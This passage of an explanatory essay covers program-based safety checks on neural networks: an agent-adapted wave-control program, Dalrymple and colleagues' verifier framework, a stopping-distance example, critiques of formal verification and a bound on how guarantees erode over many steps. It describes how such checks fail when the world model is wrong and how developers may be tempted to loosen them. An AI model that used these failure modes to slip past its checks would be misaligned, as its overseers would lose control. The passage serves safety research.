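A program used as a component only has to compete with other ways of doing the same narrow job. One of Garnier and colleagues' programs uses a row of small jets to calm waves in a thin film of liquid. Its sensors are upstream of the jets, so it waits 11 time steps before acting, roughly the time a wave needs to reach the jet. When the agent adapted the program from five jets to ten, it kept the structure and changed a few constants, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. An engineer can review such a change directly, which would be impossible with a retrained network.

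Weng suggests a similar division of labour for robots. Small neural networks would recognize objects, programs would handle rules, safety limits and recovery from errors, and a language model would revise the programs. People could then inspect the safety limits, but not the object recognition those limits rely on.

### Checking a network with a program

A program can also check a network's outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows the AI to remain a black box, but it needs a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI or its output against both.

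Suppose a network drives a car, and a short program passes on its commands only if the car could still stop within the clear road ahead. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. With 50 metres clear, the program lets the car continue. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so stopping would take 100 metres. If the program still assumed the original braking rate, it would approve a dangerous command even though its code contained no errors.

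In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach has "just moved" the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is also extremely sceptical that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

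```
(1 − ε)^n
```

With ε = 0.001, that is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A check on a long-running agent therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or one that allows for a wide range of possibilities and so blocks some safe actions. The second option reduces the agent's performance, which may tempt developers to loosen the check.

Stopping distance is also unusually easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, what the user does next and much else that a short program can't represent. They suggest that specifications could use neural networks to recognize such concepts, but then people would have to trust the network in the check as well.
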